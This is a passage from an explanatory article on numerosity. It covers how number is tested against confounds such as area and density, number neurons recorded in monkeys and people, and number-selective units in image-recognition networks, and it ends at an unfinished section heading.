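# Number-selective units and the representation of numerosity in vision networks

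## What numerosity is and how a network is tested for it

Numerosity is the number of discrete items in a display, as an observer perceives it or a system represents it without symbols such as numerals or number words. A bowl of seven cherries has a numerosity of seven even if nobody present can count. People, monkeys and crows can all judge numerosity roughly at a glance, and their brains contain number neurons, nerve cells that fire most in response to a particular number of items. Researchers have reported units that behave similarly in artificial neural networks for image recognition, including untrained networks. Such a unit might respond most strongly to four objects, less to three or five, and hardly at all to twenty.

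Adding objects to a picture changes more than their number. The objects take up more of the picture, they usually sit closer together, and their total edge length increases. A unit could respond to any of these changes and, in a test that doesn't control for them, appear to respond to number. Such a test therefore can't show that the network has a sense of number.

### Counting, estimating and responding to something else

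The word "counting" covers at least three things. Exact counting means pairing each object in turn with the next numeral, as *Over-specification of small, borderline cardinalities and color in referential communication* defines it. It is accurate but slow. According to *Task-irrelevant spatial dividers facilitate counting and numerosity estimation*, each extra item from five upwards adds about 200 to 300 milliseconds, roughly the pace at which an adult can recite numbers aloud.

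Estimation gives an approximate number all at once. The estimate depends mainly on how many items there are, though their look and layout can bias it. Nieder (2020), in *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence*, gives two reasons to think that estimation is not just fast counting. Monkeys took about as long to respond to large dot arrays as to smaller ones, though they were a little quicker for one or two dots. They also made no more eye movements when there were more dots. Psychologists attribute this ability to an approximate number system, which they have found in infants, in adults whose language has few number words, and in many animals.

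A system can also respond to some other quantity that happens to rise with number. A kitchen scale under the bowl of cherries gives a higher reading for more cherries, and if all cherries weighed the same, a dial marked in cherries would always be right. With larger cherries, it would read too high. An image network that gives the right number for ordinary photographs might be working in the same way, so accuracy alone does not show whether it is responding to number itself. The networks in which researchers have found number-selective units mostly process an image in a single pass, with no obvious step at which they could count objects one by one. The plausible explanations for their responses are therefore estimation and reliance on a quantity that correlates with number.

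People can recognize up to about four items quickly and almost without error, which psychologists call subitizing. In 1871 the economist William Stanley Jevons published an experiment on himself in which he guessed at a glance how many beans lay in a box. He was always right up to four and often wrong from five, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Brain Perceives Small Numbers Better* (2023) recounts. Each extra item in the subitizing range adds only 50 to 80 milliseconds. It remains unclear whether subitizing is a separate mechanism or the easy end of estimation, and *Kicking the mental number line* (2026) cites several studies that found no clear boundary between the two. A network's good performance on one to four objects may be weak evidence of how well it handles twenty.

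### Weber's law

Estimates of larger numbers go wrong in a regular way. Weber's law, which also describes judgements of weight, brightness and much else, holds that the smallest difference an observer can detect is a fixed fraction of the starting amount:

ΔI / I = c

Here I is the starting amount, ΔI is the just-noticeable difference and c is a constant, the Weber fraction. Suppose someone can only just tell 10 dots from 12. The difference is 2, so the fraction is 2/10, or 0.2. The same person needs a difference of 4 at 20 dots and 10 at 50, so how hard two numbers are to tell apart depends on their ratio.

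Two effects follow from the law. The distance effect is that numbers are easier to tell apart when they are further apart, so 10 against 15 is easier than 10 against 12. The size effect is that larger numbers are harder to tell apart when the gap is the same, so 20 against 22 is harder than 10 against 12. Garsmeur, Morand and Knops (2026), in *Dissociation of Size and Distance Effect in Numerical Magnitude Comparison*, had 33 people pick the larger of two dot arrays, one of which always held 55 dots. The participants took 743 milliseconds on average when the other array held fewer than 55 dots and 815 when it held more. That fits the law, because 65 is as far from 55 as 45 is, but the ratio of 65 to 55 is closer to one than the ratio of 55 to 45.

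Under a related rule, Fechner's law, perceived number is proportional to the logarithm of the real number. On a logarithmic scale, the steps from 10 to 12 and from 20 to 24 have the same length. A plot of how often a subject mistakes other numbers for a target such as ten is a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail towards larger numbers, and it becomes symmetrical when the number axis is logarithmic. Nieder reports this pattern for people, macaques and crows. The Weber fraction depends heavily on the task. When subjects had to remember one array and judge whether a second had the same number, 20 people and two macaques both averaged a Weber fraction of 0.55 for 4 to 30 dots, while adults who see two arrays side by side can distinguish ratios of around 1.1.

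Researchers look for these signatures in networks. Finding them indicates an approximate code of the kind that animals have, but does not identify what the code represents. Burr (2026) points out in *Is number a primary perceptual attribute?* that sensory systems in general tend to follow Weber's law. A unit that measured total dot area could therefore also show distance and size effects.

### Why one display cannot rule out everything else

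The usual suspects are these:

- item size, the area of a single item
- total area, the area of all the items together
- contour length, the summed outlines of the items
- density, the number of items per unit of area
- convex hull, the area inside a rubber band stretched around the whole group
- contrast, the amount of variation between light and dark across the image

The table shows four attempts to double the number of dots in a display without changing anything else. The original display has 8 dots, each 4 millimetres in radius, scattered over a circular field 4 centimetres in radius. *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* (Park and Huber, 2022) lists the formulas used. The area of the field stands in for the convex hull.

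| | 8 dots | 16 dots, same dot size and field | 16 dots, same total area | 16 dots, same total contour | 16 dots, same dot size and density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of one dot (mm²) | 50 | 50 | 25 | 13 | 50 |
| Total area (mm²) | 402 | 804 | 402 | 201 | 804 |
| Total contour (mm) | 201 | 402 | 284 | 201 | 402 |
| Area of the field (cm²) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 101 |
| Density (dots per cm²) | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

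When the number of dots doubles, holding one visual property constant changes another. If the dots shrink so that their total area stays at 402 square millimetres, their total perimeter still rises by 41 per cent. If the field grows to keep density the same, the area of the convex hull doubles. Contrast also depends on these properties. With white dots on black, total dot area determines the picture's average brightness, and total perimeter determines the amount of edge.

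No stimulus design can vary number while holding all other visual properties constant, because number is arithmetically tied to some of them. As DeWind and Brannon (2016) note in *Significant Inter-Test Reliability across Approximate Number System Assessments*, number equals total area divided by average item area, so fixing two of these quantities fixes the third. Number also equals density times the area over which the items are spread.

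The standard control is to use several sets of images, each holding certain non-numerical quantities fixed while number varies. One set might fix total area, and another might fix density. Nieder argues that if the responses of an animal, a person or a network unit vary with number in the same way across all the sets, we can safely conclude that they are responses to number.

Gebuis and Reynvoet (2012), in *The Role of Visual Information in Numerosity Estimation*, think this is not safe at all. Controls of this kind defeat an observer who relies on one cue throughout, but not one who combines several. They showed 29 people arrays of 12 to 44 dots in which no single cue went up or down consistently with number. The estimates still shifted with the cues: people reported more dots when the hull was wide, the density low or the total area small, with average shifts of up to 2.8 dots for arrays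 of 28. The two psychologists concluded that people have no separate sense of number and work it out from a weighted mix of cues. That goes further than the data require, since an observer with a real but imperfect estimate of number could show the same biases. The objection to the controls is sound all the same, and it applies with more force to a network, which can combine thousands of cues at once. (Psychologists still dispute whether human judgements of number rest on density.)

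DeWind and Brannon instead measure how much each quantity influences a subject's choice. They describe every array by its number and two quantities that can vary independently of it. "Size" is total area multiplied by item area, and "spacing" is hull area multiplied by the area available per item. A statistical model predicts which of two arrays the subject will choose from the logarithms of the ratios of number, size and spacing between them, and gives each a weight. These weights can show what the subject relied on. Someone who judged purely by number would have zero weight on size and spacing. Someone who judged purely by total area would have equal weights on number and size, because the logarithm of total area is half the logarithm of number plus half the logarithm of size.

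*Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* (Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues, 2020) applied this model to 40 students. Number had by far the largest weight, but only five of the students showed no influence from size or spacing. A fair test should therefore not require a network to be completely unaffected by these features, since most people would fail it.

### The parts of a network

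An image enters a network as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. A convolutional layer applies a small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The results form a new grid, called a feature map, whose values are large wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. Each value in a feature map is the output of one unit. Most layers then apply a rectifier, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Later layers do the same to the feature maps of earlier ones, often after a pooling step that merges neighbouring values, so units deep in the network depend on larger areas of the image.

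Even one such layer can produce something close to a signal of number. Park and Huber built an untrained layer with filters of six sizes, each comparing a spot with its surroundings, and summed the rectified output of all the units. The sum rose equally with number and size and barely changed with spacing, as a measure of total area would. When they divided each unit's output by the pooled activity of its neighbours, an operation common in the brain, the slope of the sum was 0.58 for number, 0.06 for size and 0.03 for spacing. This sum rises monotonically as dots are added, whereas the response of a number neuron peaks at a particular number.

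A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a token, which is a list of numbers. One version of CLIP, a model from OpenAI that matches images with text, divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 32 by 32, which gives 49 patch tokens. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information between tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. Many of these models add an extra token, usually labelled CLS, to summarize the whole image. One patch may contain three dots, and one large dot may spread over four patches, so a network cannot count the items simply by adding up occupied patches.

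A vision-language model (VLM) combines an image encoder, now usually a vision transformer, with a model that processes text. CLIP maps images and text into a shared space, where it can compare an image with captions that name different numbers. Models that write answers, such as LLaVA, use a connecting module to convert the encoder's output into tokens that a language model can process alongside the words of the question. When a VLM miscounts, the error may arise in the encoder, in the connection, or when the language model converts an internal quantity into a written numeral.

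### Tuning curves and probes

To examine a single unit, researchers show the network many images for each number of items and plot the unit's average response to each number. The plot is a tuning curve, and the number at its highest point is the unit's preferred numerosity. If units resemble number neurons, their curves have a peak, and units that prefer larger numbers have broader curves, as Weber's law predicts.

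A unit whose response peaks at one number may be responding to another property, such as the total area of the dots. For example, a unit that responds most when dots cover about 400 square millimetres would seem to prefer 8 dots if they all had the fixed size in the table. In a stimulus set that keeps total area at 402 square millimetres, it would respond equally to 8 dots and 16, and its curve would be flat. Researchers therefore compare a unit's curves across stimulus sets, and call the unit number-selective if a statistical test finds that its response depends on number and not on how the items look or are laid out.

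A network might also represent number only in the joint activity of many units, called a population code, without any single unit's response peaking at a particular number. To test for this, researchers run labelled images through the network, record the activity at some layer, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the number from that activity while the network's weights stay frozen. The probe is usually linear, meaning that it can only form weighted sums of the activity and compare them. Researchers restrict it this way because a more powerful classifier might compute the number from information that the network had barely processed.

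If a linear probe does well on new images, a weighted sum of the layer's activity can recover the number. Testolin and colleagues used a linear read-out to pick the more numerous of two images, based on the activity of 144 networks that had learned only to reproduce dot images. They trained the read-out in the same way after the networks had made one pass through their images and again after 200 passes. After one pass, its choices aligned more closely with total contour than with number, but after 200 they aligned most closely with number. Since the read-out's training had not changed, the difference had to come from the networks' internal activity.

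The same result shows how a probe can report number correctly by reading something else. *Numerosity VLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes to read the number of dots in an image from the activity of VLMs, layer by layer. The images held between 1 and 100 coloured dots, all of the same size. Total dot area therefore rises in step with number, from about 0.2 per cent of the canvas to 24 per cent, so a probe could score well by reading the covered area. The benchmark also includes images with a fixed total area. If a probe trained on the first kind still worked on the second, its success would be much harder to attribute to area. The researchers also averaged the patch tokens before training the probe on them, and an average of local responses may supply a total that the network never computes.

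A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. A VLM's encoder might represent the number in a form that the language model never uses. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since it could be present in a form that no weighted sum extracts. To find out whether a network relies on an internal quantity, researchers have to change that quantity, by removing units or altering their activity, and see whether the network's answer changes.

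## Number neurons recorded in monkeys, other animals and people

Most of the evidence for number neurons comes from electrodes fine enough to pick up the electrical pulses, or spikes, of a single nerve cell. Researchers record from a cell while an animal looks at displays with different numbers of items, then plot the cell's tuning curve. *Representation of the Quantity of Visual Items in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex* (Nieder, Freedman and Miller, 2002) reports such recordings from two monkeys, mainly in the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that helps hold information in memory and act on it.

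### Matching displays by number

The monkeys had to judge whether two displays held the same number of items. At the start of a trial, a monkey gripped a lever and looked at the centre of a screen. Between one and five dots appeared for 800 milliseconds, the screen stayed blank for a second, and another display followed. The monkey had to release the lever if the number was the same and hold on if it was different. During the recordings, the non-matching displays always had one dot more or one dot fewer than the first. The dots varied at random in size and position, so remembering the exact picture did not help.

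The researchers also used seven control sets. One kept the dots' total area the same for all numbers, and another kept their total circumference the same. Two kept the average distance between dots fixed, at a small or a large value. In the other three, the dots lay in a line, formed a triangle or another regular shape, or were replaced by a mixture of squares, bars and other items. The monkeys did about as well on these sets as on the original dots, without further training.

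Of 352 prefrontal cells, 131 (37 per cent) fired at rates that depended on number while the first display was visible, and 111 (32 per cent) did so during the blank delay. Three or four such cells would be expected by chance. Only 22 of the 131 also responded to the type of display. In area 7a, part of the parietal cortex further back in the brain, 16 of 222 cells (7 per cent) were selective for number.

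When a monkey made a mistake, the selective cells had fired less to their preferred numerosity, at 85 per cent of the normal rate during the display and 72 per cent during the delay. This is consistent with the monkeys relying on these cells, but a lapse of attention could also have weakened both the cells' activity and the decision.

The controls are less convincing for single cells than for the monkeys' behaviour. For each of the five cells it presents in detail, the paper compares responses to two stimulus sets. Comparing ordinary dots with dots of constant total area, for example, does not rule out a response to density, which rises with number in both sets. A statistical test based on a limited number of trials could also miss a weak effect of display type.

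The range of one to five dots was also too narrow to show the full tuning curves of many cells. During the display, 54 of the selective cells preferred one dot and 27 preferred five, so the experiment could show only one side of their curves. Some of the cells that seemed to prefer five may have peaked at a larger number or not at all. Nieder and Merten later argued in *A Labeled-Line Code for Small and Large Numerosities* that prefrontal cells have peaked tuning for large numbers too. *Magnitude Codes for Cross-Modal Working Memory in the Primate Frontal Association Cortex* shows one cell that fired most to six items when tested with 1 to 30. In the same paper, monkeys had to match a dot display to a series of one to four sound pulses. Some prefrontal cells were tuned to number for both dots and sounds, which no measure of dot area could explain.

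### Why tuning is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale

On an ordinary number axis, the cells' tuning curves have a longer tail towards larger numbers, as the plots of subjects' mistakes do. On a logarithmic axis they are close to symmetrical, and a bell-shaped curve describes them well:

r(n) = exp(−(ln n − ln p)² / 2σ²)

Here r is the response to n items as a fraction of the cell's peak response, p is the preferred numerosity and σ sets the width of the curve. Since ln n − ln p = ln(n/p), the response depends only on the ratio of n to p. A cell that prefers four responds equally to two and eight, because two is half of four and eight is double.

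A cell that prefers eight responds equally to four and sixteen. If the tuning width σ on the logarithmic axis is the same for all cells, this cell's curve is twice as wide on the linear axis as that of a cell that prefers four. Weber's law follows if the cells' preferred numerosities are also evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis.

Weber's law would also hold if the curves were symmetrical on a linear axis and grew wider in proportion to the preferred numerosity. Nieder and Miller (2003), in *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, used the shape of the curves to decide between these possibilities. They fitted symmetrical bell curves to the average responses of the 352 cells from the earlier study, using four different axes. For responses during the display, the fits accounted for 72 per cent of the variation on a linear axis, 83 per cent when number was compressed by roughly a square root, 86 per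 cent with roughly a cube root, and 89 per cent on a logarithmic axis. On the logarithmic axis, the curves also had nearly the same width for every preferred numerosity.

The two researchers describe the differences between the scales as consistent but small. The cube-root scale fit almost as well as the logarithmic one, and only cells that preferred two, three or four had both sides of their curves within the tested range. The data are therefore stronger evidence that the scale is compressed than that it is logarithmic. The neural curves were about 1.5 times as wide as those for the monkeys' choices. Perhaps the monkeys combined the activity of many cells, which would give a more precise estimate than a typical cell could.

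### Animals that had not learned to judge number

Training might have created these cells. Viswanathan and Nieder (2013), in *Neuronal correlates of a visual "sense of number"*, tested this with two monkeys that had learned to match displays only by colour. Each display held one to five dots in one of five colours. The monkeys chose correctly on about 98 and 99 per cent of trials. When the researchers inserted trials with black dots that could be matched only by number, both monkeys performed at chance.

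Although the task required only colour, number affected 38 of 268 prefrontal cells (14 per cent) and 32 of 238 cells (13 per cent) in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP). VIP lies at the bottom of the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal cortex. In each area, about 10 per cent of all cells responded to number and showed no detectable effect of the stimulus set. Cells selective for number were about as common as cells selective for colour. The number signal took a median of 71 milliseconds to appear in VIP and 124 in the prefrontal cortex, which suggests that it passes from the parietal to the prefrontal cortex.

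This experiment had fewer controls than the 2002 one. Half the displays had a fixed total area and density, but their contour length still rose with number, though more slowly than in the standard displays. A cell that measured contour length should have responded differently to the two sets, but the test could have missed a small difference.

In *Differential Impact of Behavioral Relevance on Quantity Coding* (2015), Viswanathan and Nieder then taught the same monkeys to match by number and recorded again from the same sites. After about two months of training, the two monkeys were right on 91 and 85 per cent of trials when the numbers differed by at least two. The share of selective prefrontal cells rose from 14 to 20 per cent, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). In VIP the share went from 13 to 11 per cent, well within chance variation. The tuning curves did not become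 sharper in either area.

Training therefore seems to matter little in VIP and perhaps somewhat more in the prefrontal cortex. The comparison is imperfect because the dots were coloured before training and black afterwards. *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex* reports a similar share in a different task, where monkeys had to produce a number themselves. About 10 per cent of 247 VIP cells were selective while the monkeys saw the instruction, and 85 cells (34 per cent) while they planned their response.

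The colour-trained monkeys had still spent their lives looking at objects. Viswanathan and Nieder suggest that number neurons develop from visual input, which always contains different numbers of things. Burr goes further and calls the tuning innate. Animals with little visual experience provide better evidence for that. Burr cites reports of number selectivity in newly hatched chicks with no previous visual experience and in larval zebrafish, as well as in the endbrain of crows. *Numerosity as a visual property* also cites the chick result as a sign that number perception may be inborn in vertebrates. The chicks saw displays during the experiment, but they had not had years of looking at groups of objects to learn from.

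### Cells that only rise or fall with number

Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found a different code when they recorded from 57 cells in two monkeys. The lateral intraparietal area, or LIP, is also in the intraparietal sulcus and helps to direct eye movements. Each of its cells responds mainly to one part of the visual field, called its receptive field. The researchers located each cell's receptive field and placed the whole display inside it.

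The monkeys saw 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 dots and then had to look at a target on the opposite side of the screen. They did not have to judge the number, but it predicted how much fluid they would receive. In each block, one number appeared in half the trials and was followed by 0.10 millilitres, while the others were followed by 0.15. The researchers varied which number was common, which let them separate the effect of number from that of the expected reward.

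Number affected the firing of 35 of the 57 cells (61 per cent), and 30 of those fired most to either the smallest or the largest number. In a regression analysis, 14 cells fired more as number rose and 17 fired less, which are monotonic responses with no peak at an intermediate number. Of the 35 cells, 34 responded the same way regardless of which number was common in a given block.

The high percentage needs some caution because the threshold for calling a cell number-sensitive was looser (p < 0.05) than in the studies by Nieder and his colleagues (p < 0.01). The researchers mixed the displays that controlled for total area, dot size and density in random order for only 14 of the 31 cells with a monotonic trend, and showed them in separate blocks for the rest. In the 14 cells tested in random order, the effect of number remained after the researchers allowed for the other quantities, but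 with only seven rising and seven falling cells, the test could easily have missed modest effects of area or density. Roitman and colleagues also note another possible explanation for the falling cells, which is that each dot might count as a potential target for an eye movement, so that more dots would mean a weaker signal for each.

Roitman and colleagues propose that monotonic cells provide input to the peaked ones. In Dehaene and Changeux's 1993 model, the first stage gives every object the same amount of activity, whatever its size. Summation units add up this activity, and a final stage converts the total into responses that peak at particular numbers. For example, if one summation unit starts to fire strongly at three dots and another at six, a cell excited by the first and inhibited by the second would respond most to four or five.

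The recordings are compatible with this idea but do not test it directly, because Roitman and colleagues recorded only in LIP and could not follow a signal from one kind of cell to the other. They also point out that Nieder and Miller had earlier found 10 number-selective cells among 77 in LIP, all 10 with peaked tuning. That study's displays were near the centre of the monkeys' gaze, which LIP cells often represent poorly, and held only one to five items. Either difference might explain why it found no monotonic cells.

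Roitman and colleagues later suggested that peaked tuning might result from training on number. The colour-trained monkeys count against this, since they had peaked cells without such training. However, those recordings came from VIP and the prefrontal cortex, so they do not rule out a monotonic code in LIP. In *Spatial Neuronal Integration Supports a Global Representation of Visual Numerosity*, Viswanathan and Nieder found that, unlike in LIP, number selectivity in VIP and the prefrontal cortex did not depend on where a cell's receptive field lay. If LIP cells provide the input, the next stage must combine signals from many parts of the visual field.

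Researchers have also switched these areas off to test whether judgements depend on them. According to *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, inactivating LIP or VIP made monkeys worse at judging colour as well as number, possibly because the areas contribute to attention or decisions in general. *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* concludes what its title states. But an earlier inactivation study by Sawamura and colleagues found evidence that number cells matter for behaviour. Switching off a whole area also affects its many other cells, so a general impairment leaves the contribution of the number neurons uncertain.

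### Recordings in people

Some neurosurgical patients have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, which allows researchers to record from single human cells. Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues (2018), in *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers*, recorded 585 cells in nine patients who were doing simple sums. The numbers appeared as one to five dots or as numerals. Sixteen per cent of the cells were selective for the number of dots regardless of the layout, but only 3 per cent were selective for numerals. Only six cells were selective for both. A classifier could identify the number of dots from the activity of the selective cells 66 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance.

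In *Distinct neuronal representation of small and large numbers* (2023), Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues had 17 patients decide whether displays of zero to nine dots held an even or odd number. Of 801 cells, 121 (15 per cent) were selective for number. Cells that preferred zero to three had narrow tuning curves of roughly equal width and fired below their resting rate for other numbers. Cells that preferred about four or more did not show this suppression, and their tuning curves widened steadily as the preferred number increased.

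The change occurs at about the point where people shift from subitizing to estimation, which supports the view that these are separate mechanisms. It also limits how far the logarithmic account applies. On that account, a cell preferring three should have a curve three times as wide as one preferring one, and zero cannot be placed on the axis because it has no logarithm. Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues (2024) nevertheless identified human cells whose activity represented zero, both as an empty display and as a numeral.

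In both of the larger human datasets, the cells were in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus. Medical need determined where the electrodes went, so these recordings provide little evidence about the parietal and prefrontal areas studied in monkeys. The patients had also used numbers all their lives. *Intracranial recordings show evidence of numerosity tuning in human parietal cortex* describes recordings closer to the areas studied in monkeys, but from only three people. Two of them had parietal sites that were tuned to number and did not respond to faces, houses or letters. Each electrode picked up the combined activity of many cells, so it could not show how individual cells were tuned.

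### Number in scans of the human cortex

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) works on healthy volunteers and can cover the whole brain. It measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Each measurement comes from a small block of tissue, called a voxel, that contains a great many cells. A voxel could respond most to four items because many of its cells do, or because the combined activity of cells with different responses peaks at four.

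Burr credits Piazza and colleagues (2004) with the first fMRI evidence of number selectivity in the human parietal cortex. They used adaptation, the tendency of neural responses to weaken when a stimulus repeats. If a region's response declines over a run of displays with the same number and recovers when the number changes, the region distinguishes the two numbers, or something that changed along with them. Harvey and colleagues (2013) later found maps in which preferred numerosity changes in an orderly way across the cortical surface.

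A later study by Cai and colleagues mapped larger numbers with total dot area held constant, so dot size and density were perfectly correlated with number. *Distinct neural representational geometries of numerosity in early visual and association regions* (Karami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a map could reflect dot size instead, especially since researchers had already found overlapping maps of number and object size. Cai and colleagues also presented the numbers in strictly rising or falling order, so participants could anticipate the next one.

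Karami and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these quantities. They scanned 31 adults looking at displays of 6, 10, 17 or 29 dots, with every combination of number, four average dot sizes and two field sizes. For each pair of displays, they measured how much the activity pattern in a brain region differed. They then tested how well differences in number predicted these differences after accounting for dot size, total area, field area and density.

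Number contributed independently to activity in almost every visual region examined, starting with V1, the first area of the cortex to process images. The effect was strongest in the intraparietal sulcus and in part of the ventral stream, a pathway along the underside of the brain that helps to recognize objects. Field area often predicted activity better than number did, particularly in early visual areas. Average dot size made no detectable contribution anywhere. The analysis makes it unlikely that density or total area alone explains the number effect, but it did not include contour length or contrast, and early visual responses may vary with contrast.

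Karami and colleagues also plotted the displays so that those with similar activity patterns lay close together. The four numbers formed a roughly straight line in early visual areas and a curve in the parietal cortex. Monotonic cells might produce the line and cells with peaked tuning the curve, which would fit the two-stage account. In simulations, however, peaked cells produced the curve only when their tuning was narrower than earlier imaging had found. The curve might instead have appeared because the parietal areas distinguished the ends of the range, six and 29, from the numbers between them.

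Another 2025 study by Karami and colleagues, which Burr describes, combined MRI with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond. The signal for number appeared before the signals for density and other non-numerical quantities. This is evidence against the idea that the brain derives number from density, although a weak early density signal might have gone undetected.

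## Number-selective units in networks trained to classify objects

Before anyone reported peaked tuning in an image-recognition network, a simpler network had developed a monotonic code like the one Roitman and colleagues found in LIP. Stoianov and Zorzi (2012), in *Emergence of a ‘visual number sense’ in hierarchical generative models*, trained this network on 51,200 small black-and-white images, each with up to 32 objects of varying size. The network was generative, meaning it learned to reproduce its input. It had an image layer and two hidden layers, and it received no information about how many objects an image contained. *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* compares this kind of training to learning by observation, with no task or feedback.

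After training the network, Stoianov and Zorzi measured how strongly each unit in the second hidden layer depended on the logarithm of number and on the logarithm of total area. Some units depended on number but hardly on area. The average activity of these units followed the logarithm of number closely (R² = 0.82) and stayed about the same when total area changed.

The connections between the layers suggest how this worked. Most first-layer units compared a spot in the image with its surroundings. Each number unit received strong input from those covering one part of the image, and inhibition from a few first-layer units that tracked total area. The inhibition offset the extra input from larger objects, so the number unit's activity reflected how many objects were in its part of the image.

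Stoianov and Zorzi also trained a linear classifier on the second layer's activity to decide whether an image contained more than 8 objects, or more than 16. The classifier was correct on 93 per cent of new images. Its Weber fraction was 0.15, about the same as for human adults, and stayed between 0.13 and 0.17 on four other sets of images that controlled for object size, total area, shape and density.

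However, little besides the number, size and position of the objects varied in the training images, so representing number would help a network reproduce them. Stoianov and Zorzi themselves asked whether a network trained on natural images, where number is less prominent, would also learn to represent it.

### A network for naming objects in photographs

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a convolutional network on photographs, then tested it on images of dots. The network took a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and passed it through eight convolutional layers and five pooling layers. Each pooling layer kept only the largest value in every two-by-two block of units. The last of the 13 layers had 768 feature maps of 7 by 7 units, or 37,632 units, each of which could respond to any part of the image. The 49 units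 in a feature map apply the same weights at different positions, so they are not independent detectors.

The network also included a form of normalization:

b = a / (k + α Σ aⱼ²)^β

Here a is the unit's activity before normalization and b is its activity afterwards. The sum runs over 15 units at the same position in neighbouring feature maps, with k = 2, α = 0.0001 and β = 0.75. Nasr and colleagues compare this step to lateral inhibition, in which nearby nerve cells suppress one another. However, if typical activities are around 1, the sum multiplied by α adds only about 0.0015 to k, which changes the output by less than 0.1%. This step is therefore unlikely to remove most of the influence of dot size, as normalization did in Park and Huber's untrained layer.

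The network learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, such as "box turtle" or "tennis ball", by going through about 1.2 million labelled examples from the ImageNet collection ten times. After training, it classified 49.9 per cent of 50,000 new photographs correctly, compared with 0.1 per cent expected from guessing. The task did not require it to report the number of objects. Nasr and colleagues then removed the part of the network that chose the category and examined the last layer before it.

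### How they selected the units

The test images showed 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30 items, which makes 16 different numbers. For each number there were seven images in each of three stimulus sets, 336 images altogether. Nasr and colleagues chose this amount to match the earlier experiments with monkeys. The sets were as follows:

- In the standard set, the dots had a radius of about 7 pixels and varied in position.
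- In the first control set, the total area of the dots was always 1,200 pixels, and the average distance between pairs of dots was 90 to 100 pixels.
- In the second control set, the items were circles, rectangles, ellipses and triangles. Their convex hull was a pentagon with a constant perimeter whenever there were more than four items.

Nasr and colleagues ran a two-way analysis of variance on each unit's 336 responses. This method divides the variation in the responses into a part associated with number, a part associated with the stimulus set, an interaction (how much the effect of number differs between sets), and the remaining variation among images with the same number from the same set. They counted a unit as number-selective if number had a significant effect (P < 0.01) and neither the stimulus set nor the interaction did.

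A unit that measured total area should fail the test, because its response would change with number in the standard set but not in the first control set, producing a significant interaction between number and stimulus set.

Of the 37,632 units, 3,601 (9.6 per cent) passed. If the units had responded at random, about 1 per cent, or 376, would have met the requirement for number, so chance alone does not explain the result. A more serious problem is that the other two requirements are easier to meet when the test is weak, and seven images per combination may be too few to reveal an influence of the stimulus set. *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity* (Brandes, Groot and Alhama, 2025) applied a similar analysis with many more images, 16,000 of everyday objects, to an object-trained network with the same number of units in its last layer. Only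 147 units (0.39 per cent) passed.

The three sets also leave some quantities, including contour length, free to rise with number. From 6 to 30 dots, contour length rises fivefold in the standard set and about 2.2-fold in the first control set, where the dots shrink to keep their total area constant. A unit that measured contour length would therefore respond differently in the two sets, and the analysis could detect this if the difference were large enough.

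Density is harder to rule out. Nasr and colleagues describe the first control set as having equal density, but they held the average distance between dots constant. If 30 dots are as far apart on average as 6 dots, they spread over roughly the same area, so their density is about five times as high. Density also rises with number in the second control set, because the convex hull stays the same size, and in the standard set if the dots always scatter over the same area. A unit tuned to density would therefore appear tuned to number in all three sets.

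A density-tuned unit could still fail the test if the same number of dots had a different density in each set. Dots scattered at random over the whole image would be about 117 pixels apart on average, compared with 90 to 100 in the first control set. This is about a 1.5-fold difference in density, which is small next to the 30-fold range in the number of dots. The analysis would catch some density-tuned units and could miss others.

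### Preferred numbers and tuning widths

The selective units' preferred numerosities covered the whole range, but unevenly. Of these units, 1,110 preferred one item, 826 preferred two, 494 preferred four and 374 preferred six, together making up 78 per cent of the total. Only 19 preferred 22 items. The count rose again towards the end of the range, with 133 units preferring 30.

Over a third of the selective units preferred 1 or 30, the smallest and largest numbers shown. Some of these may have had no peak, as with the monkey cells at the ends of their range, although Nasr and colleagues classed only 0.5 per cent of the units in the layer as monotonic. The images did not include an empty display, which *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* later addressed.

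Nasr and colleagues averaged the tuning curves of all units with the same preferred numerosity and rescaled each average to run from 0 to 1. The curves fell gradually on both sides of the peak, and more slowly towards larger numbers. They then fitted symmetrical bell curves to the averages on the four axes that Nieder and Miller had used for monkey cells. The fit was significantly better on the square-root, cube-root and logarithmic axes than on the linear one, but did not differ significantly among the three compressed axes.

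On a linear axis, the fitted curves were wider for units with higher preferred numerosities (r = 0.96), but on a logarithmic axis their width showed no significant trend (r = 0.20, P = 0.47). Weber's law predicts a constant width on a logarithmic axis, and units that responded at random would not produce it. As with the monkey cells, the data show that the scale is compressed, but not that it is specifically logarithmic.

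The location of the peak in an averaged tuning curve is partly a product of the method. Every unit must respond most to some number, even if only by chance, so when researchers group units by that number and average the same responses, the curve must peak there. The gradual slopes on either side are better evidence of real tuning. Rescaling the curves also hides how much each unit's response changed with number.

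Nieder and Merten checked for the first problem in their recordings from monkeys. They determined each cell's preferred numerosity from a random half of the trials, and again from the other half. The two results agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.80. Nasr and colleagues report no such check for the network.

### Matching two images by number

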